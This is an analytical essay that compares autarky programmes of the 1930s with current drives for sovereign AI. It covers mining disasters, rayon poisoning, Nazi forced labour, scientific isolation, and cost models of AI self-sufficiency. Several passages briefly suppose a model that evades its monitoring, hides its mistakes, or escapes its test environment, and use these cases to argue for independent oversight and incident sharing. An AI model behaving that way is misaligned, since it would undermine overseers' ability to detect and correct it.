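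Gresford shows that ordinary commercial pressure could make a mine this dangerous, without a dictatorship or an autarky programme. The two cases differ more in what happened afterwards. Lawyers for the Welsh miners questioned the managers in public, so other mine owners and inspectors could learn what had gone wrong. The detailed accounts of Arsia stayed in private letters and government files.

The Istrian coalfield remained dangerous after Italy lost it. The Press' *Mine Disaster in Istria* (1948) reported another explosion in March 1948, when the field belonged to communist Yugoslavia. The explosion killed 71 people according to the Yugoslav news agency and about 300 according to reports from Trieste, and many of the victims were German prisoners of war and Italians. A year later, the Otago Daily Times' *Coal Pit Disaster South of Trieste* (1949) put that toll at 100 and reported that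 a roof fall had killed 18 more miners. The coal seams must therefore explain part of the danger. But Yugoslavia was also a one-party state that wanted coal quickly, so these disasters cannot show how safe the mine would have been without pressure from the state.

Autarky added four conditions at Arsia: a monthly output target, working hours set from outside, customers who could not buy elsewhere, and a workforce that grew faster than anyone could train it. Each could make a dangerous mine more dangerous, but we cannot tell from one coalfield's records by how much.

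### Carbon disulfide in the fibre factories

In the fibre industry, the harm was slower and easier to hide. Viscose, the process behind most rayon and staple fibre, uses carbon disulfide to dissolve wood pulp so that machines can spin it into thread. Workers breathe in the vapour, which attacks the brain and nerves. By the mid-nineteenth century, French doctors had described its effects on rubber workers, including impotence, nerve damage and insanity. In 1925 two factory inspectors, Thomas Legge in Britain and Giovanni Loriga in Italy, published warnings about the artificial silk industry and advice on protecting its workers, but neither man was heeded.

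Italy had some of the best research on the disease. The Turin physician Gustavo Quarelli described hundreds of cases over more than a decade and presented his findings to an international congress in 1928. Almost 30 per cent of his patients showed disturbances of movement, and he later described cases resembling Parkinson's disease. Iavicoli, Valenti and colleagues (2020), in *Making the Difference in Occupational Health*, explain why the official figures missed so many cases. Workers with acute psychosis went to asylums, where occupational disease specialists did not see them. Other workers quit before anyone diagnosed them. Over five years, turnover reached 120 per cent among women and 90 per cent among men.

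Riccardo Gualino, the founder of Italy's largest rayon company, gave generously to the institute in Turin where Quarelli taught, but this did not stop Quarelli from publishing. His research had little effect on the factories, where the pace of work increased and health care remained poor. In 1939 he published a study of impotence among poisoned workers that stressed its importance for "the racial problem". By then, it seems, it was more useful for a doctor to appeal to concern about the nation's birth rate than to concern for the workers.

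Companies in the United States hid illness among their workers without a dictatorship's help. *Rayon, an Epidemic of Insanity* (Blanc, 2017), an article drawn from Blanc's book *Fake Silk*, describes a telegram that the toxicologist Alice Hamilton received in March 1933 about an "epidemic of mental cases" at a rayon factory. She replied the same day but never received an answer. The telegram had come from Delaware, whose only rayon producer later refused to admit her to its plant. A former employee, Emily Bowing, sued that company and lost, after its doctors had blamed her symptoms on her marriage, her finances and her womb. A worker at the Glanzstoff plant in Tennessee reported that as many as 27 women had fainted in one day.

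American law gave the companies little reason to change. In 1929, Hamilton counted 38 states that did not compensate workers for illness caused by their work. Fascist Italy was ahead of those states on paper, because a 1935 decree made insurance compulsory for occupational disease as well as accidents. But compensation depended on a correct diagnosis, which a patient in an asylum was unlikely to get.

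Hamilton's reply to the telegram also noted that fire insurers usually insisted on sealed machinery and exhaust fans in the room where workers handled carbon disulfide, because the chemical is highly flammable. The same equipment protected the workers' lungs. Insurers demanded it because they would have to pay for a burned factory, whereas in most states nobody had to pay compensation when a worker went insane.

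These cases make it hard to blame autarky for the poisoning, which began earlier and also happened in democracies. Autarky did, however, make the poison harder to avoid. Blanc points out that rubber makers could replace carbon disulfide with other chemicals, but viscose makers could not. Once the German government had ordered spinning mills to blend staple fibre into their yarn, producing more fibre meant more work with the poison. The National Academies' *Carbon Disulfide* records many cases of chronic poisoning in the viscose industry during the Second World War, mostly with damage to the nerves of the limbs.

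Because she worked in a democracy, Hamilton could correct herself and criticise the industry in public. In her 1934 textbook she had suggested that American plants were safer because they used more machinery. Two years later she told a medical society in Massachusetts that the danger needed urgent study, and she later searched the records of Pennsylvania mental hospitals for rayon workers. But progress was slow. When the US workplace safety agency tried to tighten its limit on carbon disulfide in the late 1980s, the industry stopped it in court.

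### Nazi Germany's campaign for healthy workers

In Germany, however, the Nazi state took occupational medicine seriously. In 1943 Germany became the first country to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer as an occupational disease. Robert Proctor's *Occupational Carcinogenesis*, a chapter of his history of the Nazi campaign against cancer, finds that the regime's concern for public health was genuine but limited to people it considered racially valuable. Officials also admitted that the production drive was creating new dangers. Hans Reiter, the president of the Reich Health Office, said in a 1939 speech that the growth of rayon had exposed more workers to hydrogen sulfide, another poisonous gas from the viscose process. He also listed lead poisoning from petrol additives, benzene injuries from rubber solvents, and lung damage from the paint sprayed on aircraft.

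Proctor concludes that the regime protected German workers only where this did not interfere with production schedules. Preventing disease often required slow, careful engineering, and the war favoured quick solutions. He thinks the Nazi years must have caused extra cancers despite progress in industrial hygiene, though he finds it difficult to estimate how many. Similarly, Reiter's list names the hazards but cannot show how much rates of illness or injury rose.

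The policy's purpose also limited whom it protected. Hermann Hebestreit, of the Nazi labour organisation, wanted to shorten the time between a worker's retirement and death, ideally to zero. The regime murdered about 200,000 patients in German hospitals but spared many who could do productive work. A health policy of this kind had much more reason to prevent an injury that took a skilled man off the production line than a cancer that appeared after he retired.

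German medical research is good evidence that a state can pay for excellent work on safety while its production targets make workplaces more dangerous. Government spending on such research does not show whether factories use the results.

### Forced labour

The regime dropped even this limited protection for people it did not value. IG Farben paid the SS three or four marks a day, depending on skill, for each prisoner who worked at its synthetic rubber plant at Auschwitz. When prisoners became too weak to work, the SS took them away, murdered many of them in the gas chambers at Birkenau, and sent others to replace them. When a prisoner was injured or died, the company lost little more than the time it took to show a new prisoner what to do. Thousands died this way, and the plant never produced any rubber.

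The viscose industry used forced workers too, some of them from nearby concentration camps. At a factory the Germans built in occupied Łódź in 1940, at least one worker a month developed acute psychosis. They sent the victims to a psychiatric hospital, where German police later murdered the patients. The records were destroyed, and the poisoning might have been forgotten if a Polish doctor had not described it in 1948.

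An ordinary employer that hurts people may have to pay compensation and higher wages, or may find that nobody wants to work for it. A month after the Arsia explosion, the mine was short about 1,600 underground workers, and output fell sharply. Prisoners in the camps could not leave, sue or ask for more money, so the firms that used their labour faced none of these pressures. The camps show clearly how some private firms behaved when the state freed them from the consequences of harming people, although racial ideology and war made that system possible, and neither follows from a policy of self-sufficiency.

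### What would carry over to AI

Similar failures could happen in AI, most easily where a government wanted models quickly and had a lot of influence over a developer's chips, contracts or management.

At Arsia, the warnings reached the prefect, the supervising officer and officials in Rome, but they failed because the people who could have stopped the work also wanted the coal. For the same reason, a hotline to the ministry might not be enough for a safety engineer at a state-backed AI developer who finds that a new model sometimes evades its monitoring. The engineer's warning would be more useful if it went to a body that could halt the release and had no deadline of its own to meet. It would also help if the government could not quietly replace the developer's chief executive with someone more willing to proceed.

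Insurance could help if it covered the right losses. An insurer that would have to pay for stolen data or a broken service will ask about those risks, as the fire insurers asked about exhaust fans. It will have little reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger plan an attack, unless the law makes the developer liable for that harm and requires insurance against it. The insurer would also need the power to act on what it found, for example by suspending cover until the developer fixed a fault.

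Very large accidents would still be a problem. Families of the Arsia dead received less than the families of men killed in earlier accidents, partly because there were so many families to compensate. Similarly, an AI developer or its insurer might run out of money before compensating all the victims of a catastrophe. The threat of having to pay would then be weakest for the worst accidents, and a government would have to rely more on rules and inspection.

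An inspector who has to judge both safety and speed will probably still do some safety checks, as the labour inspectors at Arsia did when they checked the first-aid boxes. A government evaluator who also had to get domestic models into service might run every required test but accept a weak explanation for a strange result. Incident counts could make this harder to notice. Rude answers and short outages are frequent and easy to reduce, so the total might fall while a rare and far worse failure became more likely. A regulator would do better to track severe incidents and near misses separately from minor ones, and to protect the jobs of people who report them.

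AI differs most from mining in who gets hurt. The miners at Arsia could see dry dust and missing props, and some refused to go underground. A dangerous AI model may not threaten the people who build it. Its victims could be hospital patients whose records system fails in an attack, in a country that had no part in developing the model. They would have no job to leave and might never learn which developer was responsible. Developers would then face even less pressure from the people at risk than the Arsia company did, unless courts or foreign governments applied it on the victims' behalf. But AI staff with rare skills can resign and find other work much more easily than an Istrian miner with a family to feed, so their warnings may be harder to ignore.

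## Science and foreign know-how: measured effects of closing a country off

When researchers leave a country or lose touch with colleagues abroad, the harm is hard to see, but economists have measured some of it. A government can close off a country's science by expelling researchers, cutting off those who stay from foreign work, keeping results secret, or refusing to license inventions to foreigners.

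Most of the measurements concern expulsion and lost access, because there were natural experiments for both. In a natural experiment, an event affects some people but not others for reasons unrelated to what the researcher is measuring, so the unaffected people can serve as a comparison group.

### Expelling scientists

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law removing Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. The law's effects are evidence about expelling academics rather than about self-sufficiency, because it was part of the regime's persecution of Jews.

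German universities dismissed 18 per cent of their mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors had contributed 47 per cent of the profession's recent output when articles are weighted by citations.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used this unevenness to study the 690 people who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He estimates that a fall of one standard deviation in the average quality of a department's professors made its students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points less likely to become a full professor. These effects are large, since only 24 per cent of students published in such a journal and 19 per cent became full professors. The estimate assumes that the dismissals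 affected students only by changing the quality of their professors. That would be wrong if, for example, the same departments had also lost many Jewish students, but excluding Jewish students does not change the results.

The scientists who kept their jobs seem to have suffered less. In the working paper *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those whose departments had lost many colleagues did no worse than those whose departments had lost none. The published version, *Peer effects in science*, repeats this finding. But losing a co-author of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13 per cent and a chemist's by 16.5 per cent. Output fell only if the two had written something together in the previous four years.

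Waldinger's comparison between German departments cannot detect damage that the dismissals did to all of them, and he warns that his result does not mean the country's overall output was unharmed. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, report from his later work that the affected departments' output fell heavily and persistently because they hired weaker replacements. However, Waldinger's 2009 paper cites quantitative research suggesting that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States.

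Moser and colleagues studied how the United States gained from the arrival of dismissed German chemists. They identified 26 who went on to work there. They compared patenting by American inventors in 60 patent classes where these émigrés held patents with patenting in 106 classes where only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting in the émigrés' classes increased by 31 per cent relative to the other classes.

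The émigrés held just 157 American patents between them, so other people must have produced most of the increase. Many of those people were new to chemical invention. Inventors who had worked with an émigré remained more active into the 1950s, as did inventors who had worked with those collaborators.

This comparison is valid only if the two groups of fields would have grown alike without the émigrés. They would not have if the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to boom in America. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to plan an American career. This estimate was higher, at 71 per cent. However, the estimated effect is smaller after adjusting for each field's earlier growth, so some of the increase may already have been under way.

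The figures leave out the émigré physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, because they rarely patented their work and the government often classified it. American employers also turned some émigrés away. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

### Losing access to foreign research

The best evidence on losing access to foreign science comes from the First World War, before any fascist government existed. The war split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. After it ended, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926, barring them from most international conferences. Most scientists on both sides still had their jobs and laboratories, but they could no longer easily learn what the other side was doing.

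Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured delivery delays using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War and about 500 days in 1917. In 160 top journals, the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent. Scientists kept citing the other camp's prewar research as before, which suggests that they were unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite an enemy.

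To find out whether this harmed research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on the other camp with fields that had not. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the Central countries, mostly Germany, but only 6 per cent of American biologists' did. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so the calculation subtracts one change from the other:

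*effect of lost access = change in biochemists' output − change in biologists' output*

By this measure, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year after 1914. Italian physicists, who had depended on the other camp more than almost anyone, lost an estimated 55 per cent relative to a field that used only leading research from its own country. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign research lost about twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. By 1930, the fields that had depended on the other camp had still not recovered their relative position.

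The method assumes that dependent and independent fields would otherwise have developed alike. The dependent fields had been gaining before 1914, so the estimate may be too low. Leaving out chemists, whom both sides recruited to develop poison gas, does not change the result, which makes war work a less likely explanation. It is less certain how much the hostility itself mattered. Scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output, about half as much, and the difference could be due to chance.

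### IG Farben and its American partners

The autarky programmes of the 1930s depended heavily on knowledge that firms had exchanged across borders, and they did not begin with a closure of this kind. Scherner and Spoerer record that the fibre producer Glanzstoff had agreed in 1921 to share patents and technical information with the Dutch company Enka, and also had a joint company in Cologne with Courtaulds of Britain.

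IG Farben's most important partner was Standard Oil of New Jersey. The American company wanted the German process for adding hydrogen to coal because it could also help them get more fuel from crude oil. According to IPBiz (2005), a blog on intellectual property, IG Farben transferred its rights outside Germany to a jointly owned company in 1929 and received Standard Oil shares worth $35 million.

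In a second agreement, in 1930, Standard Oil and IG Farben set up a joint company, Jasco, to develop new chemical processes on equal terms, according to the trial record in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*. They had already agreed that Standard Oil would accept IG Farben's lead in chemicals worldwide and that IG Farben would leave oil to Standard Oil everywhere except Germany. Whichever firm invented something for Jasco held five-eighths of the rights and its partner three-eighths, according to the polymer education site PSLC. IG Farben supplied all the initial patents, and by 1939 Jasco owned the rights to the Buna process.

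Technical knowledge about rubber flowed mainly from Germany to America. In April 1932, an IG Farben manager handed Frank Howard of Standard Oil a jar of fluid made from isobutylene, a by-product of oil refining. Building on this, Standard Oil had developed butyl, a new synthetic rubber, by 1937. IG Farben received money and a secure position in chemicals, and also looked to American inventions such as Du Pont's Duprene.

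IG Farben and Standard Oil each tried to give little and get a lot, and the German government became more restrictive as war approached. In October 1938, the economics ministry still allowed firms abroad to use the patented Buna processes, but IG Farben needed its consent before passing on any "fundamental new knowledge". A defence lawyer at Nuremberg said IG Farben had nevertheless offered Standard Oil an oil-based version of the process late that year, though he had an obvious interest in making his client look cooperative.

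Standard Oil and IG Farben met in The Hague in September 1939, after the war had begun, and Standard Oil obtained the rights to Jasco's processes in the United States, Britain and France. But an IG Farben executive had written beforehand that there would be "no exchange" of experience. The United States therefore had the patents it needed in 1942 and, according to Streb, the know-how, but it did not have IG Farben's later advances, such as cold rubber. German and American firms did not resume voluntary exchange until the mid-1950s.

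Prosecutors at Nuremberg argued that IG Farben's agreements had stifled the American rubber industry, but the judges found that the prosecution had not shown any of the contracts to be a crime in itself. Whatever IG Farben intended, its partnership gave a future enemy the process for making synthetic rubber, one of the most important materials of the war. The German state had kept out foreign rubber for years while letting this process go abroad, which shows that a country can pursue self-sufficiency in goods without closing off its knowledge.

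### Which closures could reach AI

A government seeking AI self-sufficiency could use any of the four kinds of closure, but the historical measurements cover them very unevenly.

| Closure | What the evidence measures | Possible form in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling people | Students' careers, colleagues' output, and patenting in the country that received them | Refusing visas, or barring foreign-born staff from advanced projects |
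| Cutting access to foreign work | Papers by scientists who had relied on it | Banning foreign models or joint research |
| Keeping results secret | Very little, since classified work rarely appears in counts of papers or patents | Classifying training methods, or forbidding publication |
| Refusing to license | Only the reverse case: American patenting rose after the United States forced the licensing of German patents | Denying foreign customers a model or chip design |

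The evidence in the last row comes from a study that Iaria and colleagues cite. After the First World War, the American government let domestic firms use German patents without their owners' consent, and American inventors in turn patented more in the 1930s. This shows that access to inventions helps others build on them, but not how much a country loses by refusing that access.

Strict security rules could drive away some of a country's best AI researchers, even though a government that wants its own AI is unlikely to expel them on purpose. Departures can also lead to more departures. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Persecution and Escape*, find that academics dismissed by the Nazis were more likely to emigrate if they had ties to colleagues who had left early. At a frontier developer, the loss might first affect joint projects, as it did among co-authors, and later the quality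 of the people the developer trained. A safety team could be especially vulnerable if only a few people knew how to run its most difficult tests. These are inferences from university science, where people worked in much smaller groups.

The parallel with AI is weakest on lost access to foreign research. An American chemist in 1917 had to wait more than a year for a German journal, whereas an AI researcher today can download a foreign paper on the day it appears. Foreign developers get more from an open-weight model than from a paper, because they can build on the model directly. Iaria and colleagues note that the internet has made research much easier to obtain, and that the main difficulty now is picking out the best work from millions of papers.

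But downloads help only with what developers choose to release. The losses after 1914 were greatest for scientists who had relied on the very best foreign work, and in AI the best methods may never leave the company that discovered them. A model's weights also do not show how its developer chose the training data or which experiments failed. Foreign users of Chinese open-weight models are in roughly the position of Standard Oil after the Hague meeting, with the right to use a process but no guarantee of learning the next improvement. Personal contact may fill some of these gaps, but it is easier to cut off than access to a website. Social Science Space (2022) reported that international research cooperation was already breaking down in microelectronics and quantum computing because of national security concerns.

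### The case for secrecy

All of these studies treat lost knowledge as a harm, because they count papers, patents and careers. But some knowledge is dangerous, and a country might be right to keep it from spreading. If a developer finds that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it cannot take the weights back once it publishes them, and anyone who has a copy can try to remove the safeguards. Keeping the model secret gives hospitals and governments time to prepare, even if another developer builds a model with the same ability a year later.

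IG Farben's history gives this argument some support. The company's openness spread a strategic capability to a rival, which was fortunate only because the rival was fighting Nazi Germany. The studies of lost access do not contradict the argument, because if a boycott had prevented the invention of a terrible weapon, the effect would have appeared in their data only as a fall in the number of papers.

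Secrecy can also keep safety knowledge from people who need it. If one company learns that a common training method makes models hide their mistakes, every other developer using that method would benefit from knowing. A government could try to restrict access to model weights and dangerous instructions while requiring developers to share safety research and incident reports. It will sometimes be hard to decide what to share, since a detailed report on how a model escaped its test environment helps other developers fix the same weakness but may also help an attacker exploit it.

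Much would depend on how officials decided what to withhold. The German economics ministry wanted exports of new knowledge about Buna to require its approval because the knowledge was valuable rather than dangerous. A ministry responsible for AI self-sufficiency would be tempted to judge discoveries the same way, by whether they would help foreign competitors. It might then withhold better methods of testing models for the same reason as better methods of training them.

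## Models and cost estimates of AI self-sufficiency

A government that wants its own AI must decide how much foreign technology to accept and how much knowledge to share. Brookings treats AI sovereignty as a spectrum, and a country can have a lot of it in one part of AI production and very little in another. For example, a hospital in Singapore might use a model adapted to local languages, under Singaporean law, on chips designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese one.

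Analysts usually describe the parts of AI self-sufficiency as layers, because a shortage in one limits those above it. Chips and the machines that make them are at the bottom, followed by data centres and their power supply, then data, then models. Every layer needs skilled staff. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal control of a system from operational control, the practical ability to run it. A state that owns a data centre but cannot supply enough electricity or cooling has only legal control.

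No country controls every layer. Even the United States depends on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026). How much other countries can control depends largely on what each layer costs.

### The cost of keeping up

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) brings together estimates of the cost of independence. The cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. At those rates, the equivalent of today's $100 million training run will cost between $1.4 billion and $4.3 billion in three years.

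These figures cover only hardware and energy for the final training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also estimated the full development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47–67 per cent of this cost and research staff for 29–49 per cent, so a state that bought enough chips would still need researchers.

The leading companies' spending far exceeds most public budgets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

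However, the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that every eight months, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of reproducing a model to less than a quarter of the original within a year.

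Suppose a country matched the frontier today and then kept its budget constant, while the leaders' spending grew 3.5-fold each year. After four years, it could afford to reproduce a model that the leaders had trained about two years earlier. If it could buy better chips but could not learn or invent better methods, it would be about three years behind. This calculation assumes constant rates, which may not hold, but it shows how losing access to foreign research could make self-sufficiency more expensive.

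A two-year lag matters little for translating tax forms but more for cyber defence, because an attacker may be using a newer model than the defender. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore regard an older domestic model as minimum protection that still leaves a country exposed.

### Who has the computing power

About 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski took this figure from an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which took it from Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's data, from May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 per cent.

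The figure counts clusters by location, even when their owners are foreign. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A data centre in France that belongs to one of them adds to France's share but gives the French government much less control than a public one would. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate a country that adds no chips loses about 70 per cent of its share in a year.

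CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, but the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money. Those totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so they are a poor measure of what exists. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A country with a national data centre can therefore stop relying on American cloud companies but still depend on American chips.

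### What a middle-sized state can control

Brookings suggests that governments ask, for each layer, whether a disruption would hold up everything else, whether policy could improve the country's position within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether the country could make an unavoidable dependence less risky. The table applies this approach to a middle-sized state, using Woodward and Rogoyski's rough cost estimates.

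| Layer | Largely out of reach | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking machines | Making the most advanced chips at home | Buying from several suppliers, keeping a reserve, or specialising in one part of the supply chain |
| Data centres and power | Clusters on the scale of the leading companies' | Public data centres for sensitive work, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
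| Data | The volume that the largest platforms hold | Privacy law, audits and national-language collections, at modest cost |
| Models | Training at the frontier | Adapting an open-weight model, for under $10 million each |
| Staff | Matching the leading companies' research teams | Training people to test and run models, for tens of millions of dollars a year |

Some states train smaller models of their own because they fear losing access to foreign ones. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), such models now make up about 40 per cent of government-backed model projects, and all of them are far behind the frontier. But the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, which it does better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta. Apertus has a specialised use, as the surviving fibre plants did after the war.

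For most other tasks, the usual fallback is a foreign open-weight model. No government can switch off a copy that a country already holds, but the country also needs enough chips to run it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 advanced chips working together. The fallback also carries a safety risk. When British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

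### The arguments for and against self-sufficiency

Supporters of AI sovereignty are often most afraid of being cut off. A foreign government can end access to a model within days, as an American directive did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this risk to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that was enough to persuade even its European allies to pay for their own system, Galileo.

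Bargaining power is a related motive. García-Herrero and Dutta accept in *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026) that only the United States and China can approach full control of AI production. They want other states to pool enough computing power to keep essential services running if either country cuts them off. A state with this fallback could negotiate to regain access instead of accepting the supplier's terms. They argue that a shared reserve would make dependence reversible without ending it, in reply to the objection that dependent countries would only be sharing the same weakness. Nazi Germany's synthetic petrol provided similar insurance against a blockade, but a reserve limited to essential AI services would cost much less than replacing every import.

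Other supporters care most about law and language. Singapore's government paid for SEA-LION, a family of models in Southeast Asian languages, partly to avoid what one account called a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan developed a model partly as a counterweight to Chinese ones, which must follow "core socialist" values. Governments also worry that a foreign court or agency could compel a provider to hand over their citizens' data.

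Opponents think most of the money would be wasted. The World Economic Forum points to TSMC's new factories in Arizona, on which the United States is spending nearly $12 billion. When they are all running, they will still make chips a generation behind those from Taiwan, because building factories abroad does not transfer the company's experience. The Forum would rather see countries become indispensable in one specialised field, as the Dutch company ASML did by becoming the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. But ASML took decades to reach that position, so its example offers little immediate help to a country that fears losing access next year.

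Brookings warns of underused data centres, incompatible national standards and, in authoritarian countries, easier surveillance and censorship. Its donors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, which sell much of what national programmes are trying to replace. Brookings denies that donations influence its findings. The CNAS figures independently support its view that complete independence is unrealistic.

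Neither García-Herrero and Dutta nor the Forum thinks a middle-sized state should try to make everything at home. They disagree mainly about the value of a partial domestic fallback, which depends on how likely the state is to be cut off from foreign supply and how much harm that would do.

### The planner's model

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn this disagreement into an equation. Their imaginary planner has a fixed budget to divide between four areas: data (*D*), computing (*C*), models (*M*) and norms (*N*), meaning local languages, values and cultural priorities. Spending raises a country's capacity in each area on a scale from 0 to 1, with smaller gains as spending grows. The planner then adds up the four capacities, using weights that sum to 1, to get a sovereignty index:

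*S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N*

The planner also chooses a level of openness, *O*, from 0 for autarky to 1 for a highly networked country. Openness brings benefits such as foreign ideas and staff, worth *G(O) = g* ln(1 + *kO*). The logarithm means that the first foreign partnerships help more than later ones. Openness also has a cost of exposure, *P(O) = pO*, which rises at a constant rate. The planner's aim is to make *W* as large as possible:

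*W = αS + (1 − α)G(O) − λP(O)*

Here *α* is the weight on sovereignty as against the benefits of openness, and *λ* is the planner's sensitivity to risk, which we can read as fear of being cut off. The best level of openness is the point where a little more would bring exactly as much benefit as cost:

*(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp*

Solving for *O* gives:

*O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k*

If the answer is below 0 the planner chooses autarky, and if it is above 1 the planner chooses full openness.

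To see the effect of fear, take the illustrative values *α* = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4 and *p* = 0.5. When *λ* is 1, the best openness is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. If the fear doubles, the best openness falls to 0.25, and if the fear doubles again, it falls to 0. The country goes from mostly open to completely closed without any change in the foreign technology.

A government can also reduce the exposure itself. If *λ* is 2 but better contracts halve *p*, the best level of openness returns to 0.75. Singh and Sengupta recommend such measures for India, including exit clauses, local data storage and domestic backups for critical services.

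Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete autarky or full openness is rarely the best choice. This does not follow from the equation alone, because autarky is best whenever *λp* is at least *(1 − α)gk*, and they do not estimate these quantities for any country.

Singh and Sengupta advise the planner to fund each area until another rupee would add the same amount of sovereignty in all four. Data capacity (*D*) and computing capacity (*C*) also reinforce each other, adding a bonus of *θDC* to model capacity. If *θ* is 0.5 and data capacity is 0.8, raising computing capacity from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the bonus from 0.04 to 0.20. A country with excellent data and few chips therefore gains little from the data. For India, they favour investing in data and computing together, and adapting models for services such as health and agriculture before attempting a frontier model.

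### What the equation leaves out

The model treats domestic capacity and openness as separate choices. In the model, exposure harms a country with a large reserve of computing power just as much as one with none, so the equation cannot represent García-Herrero and Dutta's main argument. Spending on foreign chips also raises the computing score as much as spending on domestic ones, so the sovereignty index can rise while the country becomes more dependent on foreign suppliers.

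Singh and Sengupta recommend safety audits for models that the public uses, but no term in *W* measures harm, so the index would not fall if a developer skipped safety tests to deliver a model sooner.

Adding safety to the equation could raise or lower a country's best level of openness. In the example where *λ* is 2, each unit of openness costs 1. If sharing incident reports with foreign developers prevented harm worth 0.2 per unit, the net cost would fall to 0.8 and the best level would rise from 0.25 to about 0.38. If openness instead spread dangerous abilities and did 0.2 of extra harm per unit, the best level would fall to about 0.17. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

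The planner in Singh and Sengupta's model also has no firms to persuade and no rivals. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes competition between states by mapping how one country's measures affect another's, but it does not yet quantify those effects. A ministry could not use either model to predict whether its developers will cut testing to meet a deadline. Singh and Sengupta's equations convert money into capacity at a fixed rate, whereas Germany's new fibre firms had money but also needed their rivals' specialists.

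A government can use cost estimates to work out how much it would have to spend to stay near the AI frontier, but not to predict whether officials will stop when the project no longer makes sense. The managers of Spain's shale-oil programme knew from the start that fuel sales could not cover its costs, but the state still finished the plant.

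## China: what a self-reliance policy has done to AI developers so far

China has a self-sufficiency policy, so we can observe how AI developers respond to one as well as calculate it. The government has tried to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology since 2006, and AI chips are now one of its main concerns. Most of the leading Chinese developers are private companies, and many would rather use American chips. Some of the policy's instruments, such as import approvals and quotas for domestic goods, resemble those of the fascist programmes of the 1930s, though democracies have used them too.

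### From "indigenous innovation" to "extraordinary measures"

In January 2006 China began a 15-year plan for science and technology. Cao, Suttmeier and Simon (2006), in *China's 15-year science and technology plan*, describe its main commitment as "indigenous innovation", which was meant to give China leading positions in new science-based industries. Xinhua's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006) reports that the government also set a target of reducing reliance on foreign technology to 30 per cent or less by 2020.

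In 2015 China's State Council followed with a ten-year manufacturing programme, *Made in China 2025*, in which it complained that the country's core technologies and high-end equipment were "highly dependent on foreign countries". The council wanted China to make 40 per cent of its critical basic components by 2020 and 70 per cent later, according to USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds that Chinese companies made large technical gains but still trail foreign ones in most of the programme's sectors. They did best where an industry needed a lot of capital, had a large and often state-supported market, or was too new to have a global leader. AI chips meet the first two conditions but not the third, because Nvidia was already far ahead.

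In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told the members that China must master high-end chips and basic software and combine them in an "autonomously controllable" system, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He listed tax policy and government procurement among the tools for doing this.

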